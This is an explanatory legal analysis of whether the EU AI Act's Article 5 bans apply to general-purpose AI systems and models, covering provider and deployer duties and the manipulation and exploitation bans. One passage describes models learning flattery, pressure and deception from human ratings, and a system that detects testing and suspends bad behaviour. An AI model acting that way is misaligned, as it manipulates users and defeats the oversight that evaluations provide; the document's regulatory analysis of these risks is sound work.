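# The mistaken belief that the EU AI Act's prohibitions exempt general-purpose AI

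## What Article 5 bans, and why some think general-purpose AI is exempt

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 5 bans a short list of AI practices, and its bans were among the first provisions to apply, on 2 February 2025. Some readers take Article 5 to cover only systems built for a forbidden purpose, such as a tool for scraping faces off the internet. On that reading, a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT, which its maker offers for almost any use, would be exempt.

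That is wrong for general-purpose AI systems, which are finished products, such as chatbots, that can serve many purposes. It is partly true for general-purpose AI models, the trained networks inside those products, when a company supplies a model on its own. Much of the confusion comes from treating systems and models as the same thing.

### The eight original bans

Article 5 started out with eight bans, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out in a table. Without most of the fine print, they are:

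- (a) manipulating or deceiving people, or working on them subliminally, so that their behaviour changes and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely to;
- (b) exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, with the same threshold of harm;
- (c) social scoring, where a rating of people's behaviour or personality leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life;
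- (d) predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits;
- (e) building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV;
- (f) inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- (g) sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer things like race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation;
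- (h) identifying people remotely and in real time by their biometric data in public places for law enforcement, outside a few narrow exceptions.

The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in its guide *Prohibited practices* that a ban applies only if a practice meets all of the ban's conditions. In 2026 the EU added two more bans, on sexual deepfakes and on child sexual abuse material.

The first seven bans each cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. The eighth covers use alone. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, highlights this focus on acts. Article 5 forbids things that people do with AI systems, whereas the chapter on high-risk AI classifies the systems themselves. Article 5 therefore doesn't outlaw chatbots as such, just as it doesn't outlaw cameras, but that doesn't settle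 whether someone can break it by selling or using one.

### Who does what: one chatbot as an example

Suppose a company called Marlow licenses a large language model from an AI lab, adds a chat window and sells it to businesses as an assistant. The definitions in Article 3 determine each party's role under the Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows these definitions with the latest changes.

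Marlow is the assistant's provider because it develops the product and offers it under its own name. This is true even though the lab trained the model, and it would be true even if Marlow's only office were in Toronto. Marlow places the assistant on the market when it first makes it available in the EU as part of its business, whether or not it charges for it. The Commission counts cloud access, downloads and programming interfaces (APIs, which let other software call the assistant) as ways of making it available.

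A bank that puts Marlow's assistant on its website is a deployer, meaning that it uses the system under its own authority. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so a customer who chats with the assistant for personal purposes has no deployer's duties. This exception doesn't change Marlow's duties as provider.

The whole belief depends on the term "intended purpose", which means the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Marlow's brochure promises help with letters, summaries and customer questions, and doesn't mention manipulating anyone. If every ban depended on the intended purpose, Marlow could avoid most of them by keeping certain words out of the brochure.

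### The case for an exemption

The belief seems to be a common misreading more than a position that anyone argues for, and the published texts that come near it make milder claims. CMS's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence practices and high-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's guide, describes general-purpose models as "not inherently prohibited under the AI Act". In the same sentence, CMS warns that these models lead to banned activities in some scenarios, so it is not claiming an exemption, though a hurried reader could miss the warning. CMS also blurs the terms "model" and "system" by defining general-purpose models as AI systems with many possible purposes.

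OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* also comes close to the mistake without making it. The page describes Article 5 as a ban on "certain uses of AI technology" and tells customers to avoid them. It mentions OpenAI's own technical safeguards and never claims that the company is exempt, but a customer could conclude that the bans bind only customers. It also paraphrases the first ban as covering only techniques "intended to" distort behaviour, whereas the Act covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of doing so. Leaving out effects makes the ban look more like a rule about purposes than it is.

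The best legal argument for an exemption probably begins with the text of Article 5, which never mentions general-purpose AI. The Future of Privacy Forum notes this and describes the Commission's guidelines as having extended the bans to general-purpose systems. The guidelines are not binding, and a lawyer could argue that if they were needed to bring chatbots under the bans, the Act alone may not cover chatbots.

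She would then point to the layout of the law. Article 1 lists the "prohibitions of certain AI practices" separately from the rules for general-purpose AI models. The models have their own chapter of duties, with lower maximum fines than for breaches of Article 5 and a later starting date, August 2025. It does look as though the legislators dealt with general-purpose AI only in that chapter.

The risk pyramid can also make general-purpose AI look exempt. The European Commission's online FAQ divides AI systems into four levels: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk. It lists chatbots as an example of transparency risk, which means their providers must, for instance, tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Anyone who treats the levels as mutually exclusive will conclude that chatbots belong only to the third level, so the bans in the first don't apply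 to them.

Her strongest argument rests on the word "purpose". Four of the bans, (d) to (g), contain the phrase "for this specific purpose". Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service means supplying it "for its intended purpose", and Marlow's assistant has no forbidden purpose. The Commission also accepts in the guidelines that the bans should be interpreted narrowly, because breaches of Article 5 draw the Act's highest fines.

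### A draft that did exempt general-purpose systems

An earlier version of the argument from purpose appeared in November 2021, when Slovenia proposed a new Article 52a for the draft Act. Slovenia then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate laws. Under the Council's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), general-purpose AI systems would not count as having an intended purpose, and offering or using one "should not trigger any of the requirements under the AIA".

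In the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021) of the same month, the presidency worried that a general-purpose system may be built into another company's product, and that its original maker may have little influence over whether that product complies. The presidency's solution was to treat whoever gives the system an intended purpose, and markets it for that purpose, as the provider. In the running example, the law would have applied to the firm that resold an all-purpose assistant for screening job applicants, but not to the assistant's original maker.

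Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* read the draft as excluding all general-purpose systems from the law. That reading may be a little too broad for the bans. The accompanying recital, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), exempted these systems from the Act's "requirements or obligations". But Article 1 of the same draft used those two words for the rules on high-risk AI and listed the prohibitions separately. It is unclear whether the presidency meant to lift the bans as well.

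The Slovenian wording didn't last. By May 2022 the French presidency had proposed deleting it and bringing general-purpose systems that might serve as high-risk ones into the Act's scope, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). Industry was unhappy with the change. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, objected in 2022 that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". The federation was complaining about duties in general, not Article 5, but the belief that Article 5 exempts general-purpose AI rests on the same intuition that the Act regulates uses and so doesn't cover a product with no fixed use.

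The Act as adopted contains no such exemption. This change from the Slovenian text counts only modestly against the belief, because that text was one presidency's first, partial draft and not an agreed position that the legislators later voted down. The draft may also help explain the belief, since someone who learned about the Act from commentary written in the winter of 2021 would have read that general-purpose systems were excluded and might never have checked again.

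### What the adopted text supports

The reply to the argument from silence is that Article 5 applies to "an AI system", and a general-purpose AI system is one by definition. Article 3(66) defines it as "an AI system which is based on a general-purpose AI model" and which can serve a variety of purposes. Article 5's prohibitions therefore cover general-purpose systems without naming them, just as a speed limit for vehicles covers vans. Article 3(68), on companies that build products on top of models, likewise refers to "an AI system, including a general-purpose AI system". The basic definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and doesn't require a single declared purpose.

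So the Future of Privacy Forum's word "extend" is too strong, because non-binding guidelines can't extend a ban to products that the law leaves out. The Commission cited Article 3(66) when it wrote in its guidelines that the bans apply to any AI system, including general-purpose ones. The argument for narrow interpretation doesn't support an exemption either. A court could use it to set a high bar for "manipulative" or "significant harm", but it is hard to see how a court could use it to exclude general-purpose AI systems when the Act defines them as AI systems.

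The argument from purpose is better but still inadequate. Article 5 separately bans placing a system on the market, and the definition of that act, unlike the definition of putting into service, doesn't mention an intended purpose. Marlow clearly places its assistant on the market when it sells it online to anyone in the EU who wants it. The first two bans also apply where a system distorts behaviour as its objective *or* as its effect, so a provider can't answer a charge under them merely by showing that it didn't intend the distortion. (Those bans have further conditions, and whether a given chatbot meets them is a harder question.) The belief is strongest for the four bans that contain the phrase "for this specific purpose", where the Commission also accepts that a provider can often do less. Even in those bans, the phrase directly follows "putting into service", and the bans also cover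 placing on the market and use.

The pyramid's levels overlap. The Commission's guidelines give the example of an unlabelled deepfake. Labelling belongs to the transparency level, but leaving the label off may also amount to a deceptive technique under the first ban. The first example of banned manipulation in the Bundesnetzagentur's table is chatbots that promote self-harm to their users. The same set of Commission answers that puts chatbots on the transparency level also describes the bans on manipulation and exploitation as "particularly relevant" to AI agents, which act on their surroundings and typically have a general-purpose model inside. Marlow has to tell people that they are talking to a machine, but the ban on manipulating them still applies.

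### Where bare models stand

The belief is partly right, because the Act does have a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The legislators also distinguished models from systems in recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. Models "do not constitute AI systems on their own", according to the text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*. They need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. Where the legislators wanted the articles to include models, they named them. The definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" mention both AI systems and general-purpose AI models, but Article 5 mentions only systems.

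If the lab that licenses its model to Marlow supplies only the trained network, it places a model on the market and must meet the duties in the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models. Going by its wording, Article 5 doesn't cover that act. Once Marlow adds its chat window, there is an AI system, and Marlow is responsible for it. Under recital 100, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 100* reprints, the assistant is a general-purpose AI system if the model inside gives it the capability to serve a variety of purposes, as it plainly does here. If Marlow had restricted the assistant to booking dental appointments, it would be selling an AI system with one narrow purpose. Article 5 covers both versions, so a provider can't avoid the prohibitions by disputing whether its system is general-purpose.

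Now suppose the lab launches a chatbot of its own. According to recital 97, the lab has then placed its model on the market as well, and the duties for models continue to apply "in addition to those for AI systems". The chapter on models therefore doesn't contain all the rules for general-purpose AI, at least for any company that sells both a model and a chatbot built on it. The lab also can't avoid the prohibitions by giving the chatbot away under an open-source licence, because Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems from most of the Act but not those that fall under Article 5.

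The uncertain cases lie between the bare network and the finished chatbot, and APIs are the main one. Recital 97 lists APIs among the ways of placing a *model* on the market, while the Commission's guidelines list them among the ways of supplying a *system*. Both can be true, because it depends on what the lab supplies through the API. Many labs supply more than the network. They may add standing instructions, content filters and a search tool, which look a good deal like the "further components" of recital 97. The recital gives a user interface as its one example and doesn't specify what else counts, so a lab that sells such a package would be taking a risk if it assumed that Article 5 applied only to its customers.

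## What the Commission's guidelines expect of providers and deployers

Article 5 lists the banned practices but doesn't explain what the provider of a general-purpose AI system should do to avoid them. The Commission's guidelines address this most fully in section 2.7, which has only three paragraphs (39 to 41 in the February 2025 text).

### The guidelines' legal standing

The European Commission published the guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. It had approved only a draft by then, and formal adoption had to wait for translations into all the official EU languages, according to heise online's *AI Act in practice*. The Commission adopted the guidelines in July 2025. According to a University of Trento summary of the adopted version, BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025),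 the Commission kept its position that Article 5 can apply to general-purpose systems, that their providers should build in safeguards, and that deployers must not bypass those safeguards.

The guidelines don't bind anyone. The Commission acknowledges this in paragraph 5 and adds that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also calls its examples "merely indicative", because each case needs its own assessment. In principle, a national regulator could act against a company that had followed the guidelines, or clear one that had ignored them. Most regulators will probably stay close to the guidelines, since the Commission asks them to draw on them so that the bans mean the same thing in every member state. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* says courts are likely to find the guidelines persuasive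 too.

News coverage has sometimes confused the guidelines with the law. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, published the same week as the guidelines, says employers would be barred from tracking their staff's emotions "under" the guidelines. That ban comes from Article 5 itself and would still apply if the Commission withdrew the guidelines. The guidelines do not include the two bans that the EU added in 2026, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes in *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*.

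### What providers should do before release

In paragraph 39, the Commission writes that the prohibitions apply to any AI system, whether it has an "intended purpose" or is "general-purpose". This wording treats the two as alternatives, which comes close to the premise of the 2021 Slovenian draft that an all-purpose system has no intended purpose. But the Commission concludes that Article 5 applies even if a system has no fixed purpose.

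It then says that each company in the supply chain should take the measures it is best placed to take, given its role and its control over the system. Marlow writes the assistant's standing instructions, so Marlow is responsible for making sure they don't encourage the assistant to manipulate people. The bank decides where the assistant appears and what jobs it does there, which Marlow can't control.

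The main rule for providers is in paragraph 40. They must not release a system, general-purpose or otherwise, that is "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a way that Article 5 prohibits. "Behave" covers cases where an assistant does something forbidden itself, for instance by deceiving a customer when nobody told it to. "Directly used" covers cases where a business customer uses the assistant to do something forbidden. The Commission doesn't explain "directly", but the word presumably excludes more remote contributions. If a programmer asks the assistant for help coding a face-scraping tool, the tool does the scraping, and it would be hard to argue that the assistant is the banned system.

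The Commission explains where this rule comes from in footnote 35. All the original bans except the one on real-time biometric identification apply to "placing on the market" or "putting into service", both of which happen before customers start using the system. Marlow can therefore break Article 5 on launch day, so it must be possible to judge that day whether its assistant is a forbidden system. The Commission's test is what the assistant is reasonably likely to do.

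This argument supports some duty on providers, but it doesn't quite establish the Commission's exact test. In the text of the first ban, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Chapter II*, the words "reasonably likely" describe the harm that follows from distorted behaviour. The Commission extends them to how the system behaves and how people use it. For general-purpose systems, the argument depends mostly on "placing on the market", because the Act defines "putting into service" as supply for an intended purpose, so that term adds little.

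Providers should also take "effective and verifiable measures" to build in safeguards. The Commission's list includes safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use, transparency, user controls and information in the instructions. Marlow might test how the assistant treats distressed users, filter its worst outputs, and let customers switch off features that adapt to a user's mood. The instructions should explain what human oversight the system needs, and the terms of use should exclude prohibited practices. Since the measures should be verifiable, Marlow should probably keep test results a regulator could check.

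These expectations extend only to harmful behaviour and misuse that are reasonably foreseeable, and only to measures that are feasible and proportionate for the system and the circumstances. Marlow can't retrain a model it only licenses, so it couldn't be expected to. But it can rewrite its standing instructions, add a filter, or switch to another lab's model if tests go badly. Misuse that no sensible provider would have anticipated doesn't count against Marlow, at least until Marlow learns that it has happened.

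The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads the guidelines as requiring providers to anticipate potential uses and design safeguards for them, even when a system is meant for general use. The firm adds that the Commission expects providers to keep monitoring and updating their systems after launch. That seems right, but the firm's summary of the main rule is slightly off. It describes systems that are reasonably likely to be used "for a prohibited purpose", which leaves out systems that behave in prohibited ways unprompted. A provider that relied on this summary might check its customers' plans carefully but never test its own chatbot.

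### What deployers must not do

Deployers have fewer duties. They must not use any AI system in a way that Article 5 prohibits, and they must not bypass the provider's guardrails. The Commission presents the second duty as part of the first, so a bank apparently wouldn't break Article 5 just by disabling a filter for a harmless reason. But it would have a hard time blaming Marlow for whatever the filter would have stopped.

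Foreseeability limits a provider's responsibility but not a deployer's. In paragraph 14, the Commission interprets "use" to include any misuse that may amount to a prohibited practice, "'reasonably foreseeable' or not". The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch highlights this in *Take-Aways (AI)*. The Future of Privacy Forum understates deployers' responsibility when it describes them as responsible for "reasonably foreseeable harms". If the bank puts the system to a prohibited use that nobody at Marlow could have foreseen, the bank is still responsible, even though Marlow may not be.

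The deployer is normally the organisation, not the employees who follow its procedures and act under its control. A regulator would therefore pursue a bank rather than the clerk who typed the request.

### Bans tied to a specific purpose

In paragraph 41 the Commission accepts that providers can do much less about some bans, namely those "linked to a very specific purpose of the system". A footnote identifies these as points (d) to (h), which cover crime prediction, face scraping, emotion recognition at work and in education, biometric categorisation, and real-time biometric identification by law enforcement.

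The wording of the Act partly explains this grouping, since points (d) to (g) contain the phrase "for this specific purpose". Point (h) lacks the phrase and covers only use. Because the Commission derives providers' duties from words about supply, its expectations of providers have less support in Article 5 for point (h) than for the other four.

There is also a practical reason to expect less of providers on emotion recognition than on manipulation. Manipulation takes place in the chatbot's output, where the provider can test for it and try to prevent it. Whether emotion recognition is illegal depends mostly on facts outside the system, such as whose emotions it infers, where that person is and why someone wants to know. Blocking the function altogether would also block lawful uses, so the Commission accepts that a provider may have to rely mainly on instructions, information about human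 oversight, and restrictions on prohibited use. Where appropriate, the provider may also have to monitor whether customers respect those restrictions.

### An employer that tracks its staff's emotions

The Commission gives the example of a general-purpose system that can recognise or infer emotions. Suppose a call centre in Lyon uses Marlow's assistant, which can listen to speech, to flag which agents sound angry. The Bundesnetzagentur's examples of what point (f) bans include almost the same case, in which a call centre tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition.

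Each call also contains the customer's voice. The ban covers only workplaces and education, so it doesn't apply to inferring the customer's anger, although other rules may. The same function running on the same recording can therefore be legal for one speaker and illegal for the other, and Marlow can't easily filter out the illegal use if it receives only an audio file.

The ban has other limits, and Marlow can't see from its office whether a particular use falls within them. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, so it would seem not to cover a manager who asked the assistant to judge morale from the wording of staff emails. It also has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission interprets narrowly. BioDiritto explains that monitoring employees' general wellbeing, stress or job satisfaction wouldn't normally qualify. Detecting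 tiredness in drivers is allowed, but sources differ on why. Wilson Sonsini puts it under the safety exception, while the Bundesnetzagentur doesn't count fatigue as an emotion.

Before the sale, Marlow should therefore exclude banned emotion recognition in its terms and explain in its instructions which uses the ban covers. The exclusion would count for much less if Marlow's sales team pitched the feature to personnel departments, since sales material helps to determine a system's intended purpose.

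The call centre must not use the assistant for emotion recognition at work, and its contract with Marlow is no defence. In paragraph 14 of the guidelines, the Commission uses this very ban to explain that a deployer is bound whether or not the provider's terms exclude the use. Article 5 bans the use as well as the sale, so it wouldn't help the employer to argue that the exclusion makes the assistant a product that isn't for emotion recognition at work. The employer's duty comes from the Act, so it would be the same without the exclusion, and the two companies can't contract out of it.

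Now suppose one of the agents complains to Marlow. Once a provider knows that a particular customer is misusing its system in this way, the Commission expects it to take "appropriate measures". The Commission doesn't list them, but a warning followed by suspension of the account would be an obvious start. The provider's knowledge matters because Marlow could do little until it learned the context from the complaint.

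Marlow may also find out through its own checks, especially if it runs the assistant on a platform it controls. But those checks must comply with other EU law, and the Commission doesn't want them to become "a general monitoring of the activities of the deployers". Marlow could clearly follow up a complaint, but not read every customer's conversations on the chance of finding something. The guidelines are vague about most cases in between.

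This arrangement could tempt providers not to check for misuse, since a company that doesn't check learns of less misuse and has less to act on. The Commission only partly addresses this in paragraph 41, where it writes that monitoring may be appropriate depending on how the provider supplies the system and what information it has. That makes deliberate ignorance hard to defend for a cloud service, but less so for a company whose customers run its software on their own machines.

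### Open-source systems

Open-source systems are not exempt from any of this, as the Commission confirms in paragraph 36. But some of the expected safeguards suit them poorly. A free licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the software, which is hard to reconcile with a clause forbidding certain uses. Users who download the system can also delete its filters, and the provider can't see what happens after that. The Commission doesn't work through this case, but its feasibility test would seem to call mainly for measures before release, such as training the system to refuse certain requests, and for little monitoring afterwards.

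### Do the guidelines extend the law?

The Act's own definitions show that the Future of Privacy Forum is wrong to say the Commission's guidelines "extend" the bans to more systems. The think tank also calls the inclusion of in-house development in "putting into service" a "significant extension", although the Act's definition already mentions supply "for own use". It observes that a law aimed at practices can cover AI agents and other new kinds of system, which is a good argument that the Commission was restating the Act.

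"Extend" better describes what the Commission asks providers to do, since Article 5 doesn't mention filters, terms of use or guardrails. The safeguards in paragraph 40 probably matter because they affect whether a system is reasonably likely to do something forbidden. On that reading, a dental booking assistant with almost no safeguards wouldn't break Article 5 if it was never likely to manipulate anyone, but a persuasive companion chatbot with the same gaps might. If each safeguard were instead a separate legal duty, so that Marlow broke Article 5 merely by leaving one out, the Commission would have added to the law.

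The Court of Justice could still reject part of the Commission's test. It might decide, for example, that a provider breaks Article 5 only when the system itself carries out the prohibited practice, and that customers alone are responsible for their misuse of a system, even when that misuse was likely. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them, so the test had little support beyond the Commission's own reasoning.

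Lawyers also differ on how broadly to read the bans. Paul, Weiss finds that the Commission urges a broad interpretation throughout the guidelines, even though the Commission also writes that the bans' scope should be narrow. The firm's example is that a company shouldn't be able to escape the ban on untargeted face scraping by mixing in some targeted scraping. This makes the conflict look smaller, because it is possible to read a ban narrowly and still stop companies from evading it that way. Carefully leaving an obvious use out of a brochure looks like a similar evasion.

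The Commission's guidelines discuss the bans in terms of providers and deployers, but Article 5 never uses either word. Evans and Nance, of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, point out that this leaves open whether the bans cover anyone else. They think the bans apply to anyone who places a prohibited system on the market or puts it into service, even if it carries someone else's brand. The Act's definition of an importer supports them, because it describes a company in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name of a company from outside the EU. If Marlow were based in Toronto and sold its assistant through an importer in Rotterdam, the importer would be performing one of the acts that Article 5 names. The bans would be harder to apply to a shop further down the chain as a seller, because "placing on the market" means only making the system available in the EU for the first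 time.

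## When a chatbot's behaviour counts as banned manipulation

A chatbot with no harmful purpose can still break Article 5 if its behaviour falls under point (a), which bans manipulation and deception, or point (b), which bans exploiting vulnerable people. Both bans have demanding conditions, and some scholars doubt that a regulator could prove they were met even in a case against a bad product.

### The conditions of the two bans

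The ban on manipulation applies only when all of the following are true:

- someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- those techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have;
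- the distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission adds in its guidelines that a plausible causal link must connect the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this link as a fifth condition.

Subliminal techniques mostly involve stimuli such as images that flash by too fast to notice, so they matter less for a text chatbot than manipulation and deception. According to the Commission, manipulative techniques typically exploit people's biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances, while deceptive ones present false or misleading information. The ban also applies when users notice the attempt but can't resist it.

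To decide whether a technique distorts behaviour, regulators should normally ask how it would affect an average member of the group it reaches, as they do in consumer law. If a system tailors its influence to one person, they may consider the effect on that person instead. Because chatbots adapt to each user, this exception could become the usual approach for them.

The ban on exploitation covers systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their particular social or economic circumstances. It doesn't require any specific technique. A regulator also needn't show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the Commission assumes that these groups are already less able to protect themselves. The ban still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. One of the Commission's examples is a humanlike system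 that simulates emotions and draws children into an unhealthy attachment. *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, puts this ban first among the rules for systems.

Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under the ban on exploitation, since anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may break the ban on manipulation. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), written by a Sciences Po law clinic with the European consumer organisation BEUC, criticises this gap, arguing that lonely people are among the main targets of companion apps, which are chatbots marketed as friends or romantic partners. BEUC's other objection, that the ban leaves out temporary vulnerabilities, is only partly right, since the Commission accepts that temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count.

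### Why nobody has to intend the manipulation

Intent isn't necessary, mainly because of the words "or the effect". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to distort behaviour, and the legislators later widened it to include effects.

In paragraph 82 of the guidelines, the Commission distinguishes a manipulative "objective" from the system's intended purpose, because a company that builds manipulation into a chatbot will rarely mention it in the sales material. The objective may also belong to the system itself, since the Act's definition of an AI system includes implicit objectives. Marlow therefore can't defend itself by showing that it advertised the chatbot for a harmless purpose.

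The Commission interprets "purposefully" to cover techniques that are designed to undermine free choice or "objectively aim" to do so, and it accepts that a system can acquire these without any human wanting it to. A model may learn manipulation from training data that contains a lot of it, or from human feedback, where people rate answers and the model adjusts to earn higher ratings. If flattery or pressure earns high ratings, the model will tend to flatter or pressure people. It may learn to deceive in the same way, because deception improves its performance. One of the Commission's examples is a system that recognises when someone is testing it and suspends its bad behaviour until the test is over.

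A court might not go this far. The Act refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and a judge who wanted to read the bans narrowly could decide that "purposefully" applies to both adjectives and requires a human purpose. On that reading, though, the words "or the effect" would add much less to the ban. BEUC instead connects "purposeful" to the product's intended use. That would partly restore the brochure defence, and it fits badly with what the Commission writes about objectives.

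### The well-being chatbot, without and with safeguards

The Commission's example of unintended manipulation is a well-being chatbot. Its provider wants it to promote a healthy lifestyle, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous habits, such as exercising hard without rest or water. The Commission concludes that the ban would apply, although it doesn't go through the conditions one by one.

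Suppose Marlow sells a version of its assistant as a fitness coach. The underlying model has learned from people's ratings that emotional encouragement works well, and Marlow adds no safeguards. Marlow places the coach on the market at launch. The coach detects which users are anxious about their weight and shames them for resting, which is a manipulative technique. Some of them skip rest as a result, so the technique has the effect of distorting their behaviour. If one of them has a heart attack, that is clearly significant harm, and a sensible provider could have foreseen that some users would follow the advice. The coach meets all four conditions, even though Marlow only wanted people to be fit.

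Now suppose Marlow tests the coach on simulated users before launch and discovers the problem. It rewrites the standing instructions so that the coach recommends rest and water, blocks extreme training plans, explains its limits and lets users turn off the motivational messages. Marlow still places a system on the market, but the other conditions are less likely to be met. If the coach very rarely praises an exhausted user, the manipulation is probably "merely incidental", which the Commission excludes when the provider has taken appropriate precautions. Serious harm is also less likely. In judging whether harm was reasonably likely, the Commission considers whether the provider could have foreseen it and what the provider did about it.

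The ban would therefore probably not apply, even if one user still got hurt. It might well apply if the coach kept shaming tired users in tests and Marlow launched it anyway. Unlike the 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes, this ban doesn't mention safeguards, so taking precautions helps Marlow only indirectly.

### What "suffices" means in paragraph 84

The Commission ends its example with a sentence that seems to make the ban easier to trigger. It writes in paragraph 84 that it is enough for the chatbot to be capable of distorting certain users' behaviour in a significantly harmful way and for the provider not to have taken appropriate measures to prevent this. Read alone, that sentence would put a huge number of products at risk of a ban, since almost any general-purpose chatbot could sometimes talk someone into something dangerous. It also doesn't mention the technique the chatbot uses. But the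 Commission says in paragraph 61 that every condition must be met at the same time, and in paragraph 57 that the bans should be interpreted narrowly.

The sentence is best read as a comment on the example. The Commission has already stated that the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities, which meets the requirement for a technique, and that certain users can be expected to follow its advice and suffer significant harm. It then adds that the provider's good intentions don't matter and that a regulator can act before anyone is harmed.

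Even on this reading, "capable" is weaker than the Act's own wording, which requires distortion to be the technique's objective or effect. The Commission borrows its looser standard from consumer law, where a practice need only be likely to sway an average consumer. A good argument for borrowing it is that a provider can break Article 5 on launch day, before its chatbot has affected anyone. But this argument supports a standard of likelihood, not mere capability. A regulator would have a weak case if it showed only that a chatbot could manipulate someone, with no evidence that it tended to.

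### Companion apps and cloned voices

Two of the Commission's examples concern companion apps that have much the same design and differ mainly in how they affect users. In one, humanlike features and emotional cues make users emotionally dependent and could lead to significant harm, including suicidal behaviour. This example illustrates the psychological harm that the ban on manipulation addresses. In the other, similar features make users more engaged but aren't reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency, so the ban doesn't apply.

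A general-purpose assistant could resemble either app. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people come across emotional support from AI during routine use, without looking for it, and that rules limited to companion apps miss most of these encounters. The paper, which is partly a response to a Californian law on companion chatbots, calls for such laws to cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini unambiguously. Article 5 applies to any AI system that meets its conditions, so it doesn't have this gap.

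The Commission's clearest example of deception is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as someone's friend or relative in a scam. A scammer who did this with Marlow's assistant couldn't rely on the exception for personal use, because the Commission doesn't regard crime as a purely personal activity. Marlow's responsibility would depend on how likely such scams were and what it had done to prevent them.

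### What the ban on manipulation leaves alone

Chatbots sometimes confidently state falsehoods, which engineers call hallucination. The Commission accepts that this may not count as a deceptive technique, given the current limits of the technology. This is especially so if the provider has told users about those limits and built in safeguards, and if nobody intends or deploys the system for sensitive areas such as health, education or elections. The Future of Privacy Forum is too generous to providers in saying that hallucinations are not prohibited if the provider has warned about them. A warning alone might not protect Marlow if it marketed the assistant to hospitals for advising patients.

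The ban also allows lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as transparent, accurate and respectful of people's ability to decide for themselves. A language-learning app may even use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely consent. Advertising isn't manipulative in itself. The bank could have Marlow's assistant recommend a savings account based on preferences a customer has shared. Secretly detecting when a customer is anxious, in order to sell them an overpriced loan at that moment, would be manipulation, although the ban would still require significant harm.

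A provider isn't responsible for harm from outside causes that it could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The Commission's example is a person who becomes depressed because of events in their life that the provider doesn't know about.

The requirement of significant harm probably excludes more cases than any other requirement. The Act doesn't define the term, so the Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it builds up over time and whether it can be reversed. Encouraging self-harm meets the threshold, while bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't. A chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because the stress they cause is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Manipulation below the threshold can still be illegal under other laws, including consumer law, which doesn't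 require significant harm.

### Whether a regulator could prove a case

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) considers whether the ban covers the case of a Belgian man who took his own life after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, an open-source language model. Krook thinks the ban could apply on one reading, but regards purposeful manipulation as "an exceptionally high bar". The man was already in despair, so it would be difficult to attribute his death to the chatbot alone. The company wanted to keep its users' attention and had nothing to gain from his death.

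Part of this pessimism comes from the text Krook used. Krook relies on a recital from the European Parliament's 2023 draft and describes the ban as covering techniques with the objective of distorting behaviour, leaving out "or the effect". The adopted text includes those words, so the company's motives matter much less. Causation is a real problem, but it is most serious for a court that has to decide what caused one person's death. A regulator deciding whether a chatbot can stay on the market could examine the chatbot's behaviour with many users and ask whether significant harm is reasonably likely.

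Boine (2025) argues in *The AI Act Manipulation Gap* that the ban is too narrow because it concentrates on subliminal techniques and purposeful manipulation, and so misses many of the ways in which AI can manipulate people. She proposes broader interpretations of the key terms and would define manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves". In her doctoral thesis, *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (2025), she blames the narrowness on mistaken beliefs about human rationality and free will. The Commission's guidelines partly answer her criticism by including techniques that no human chose, but courts don't have to follow them.

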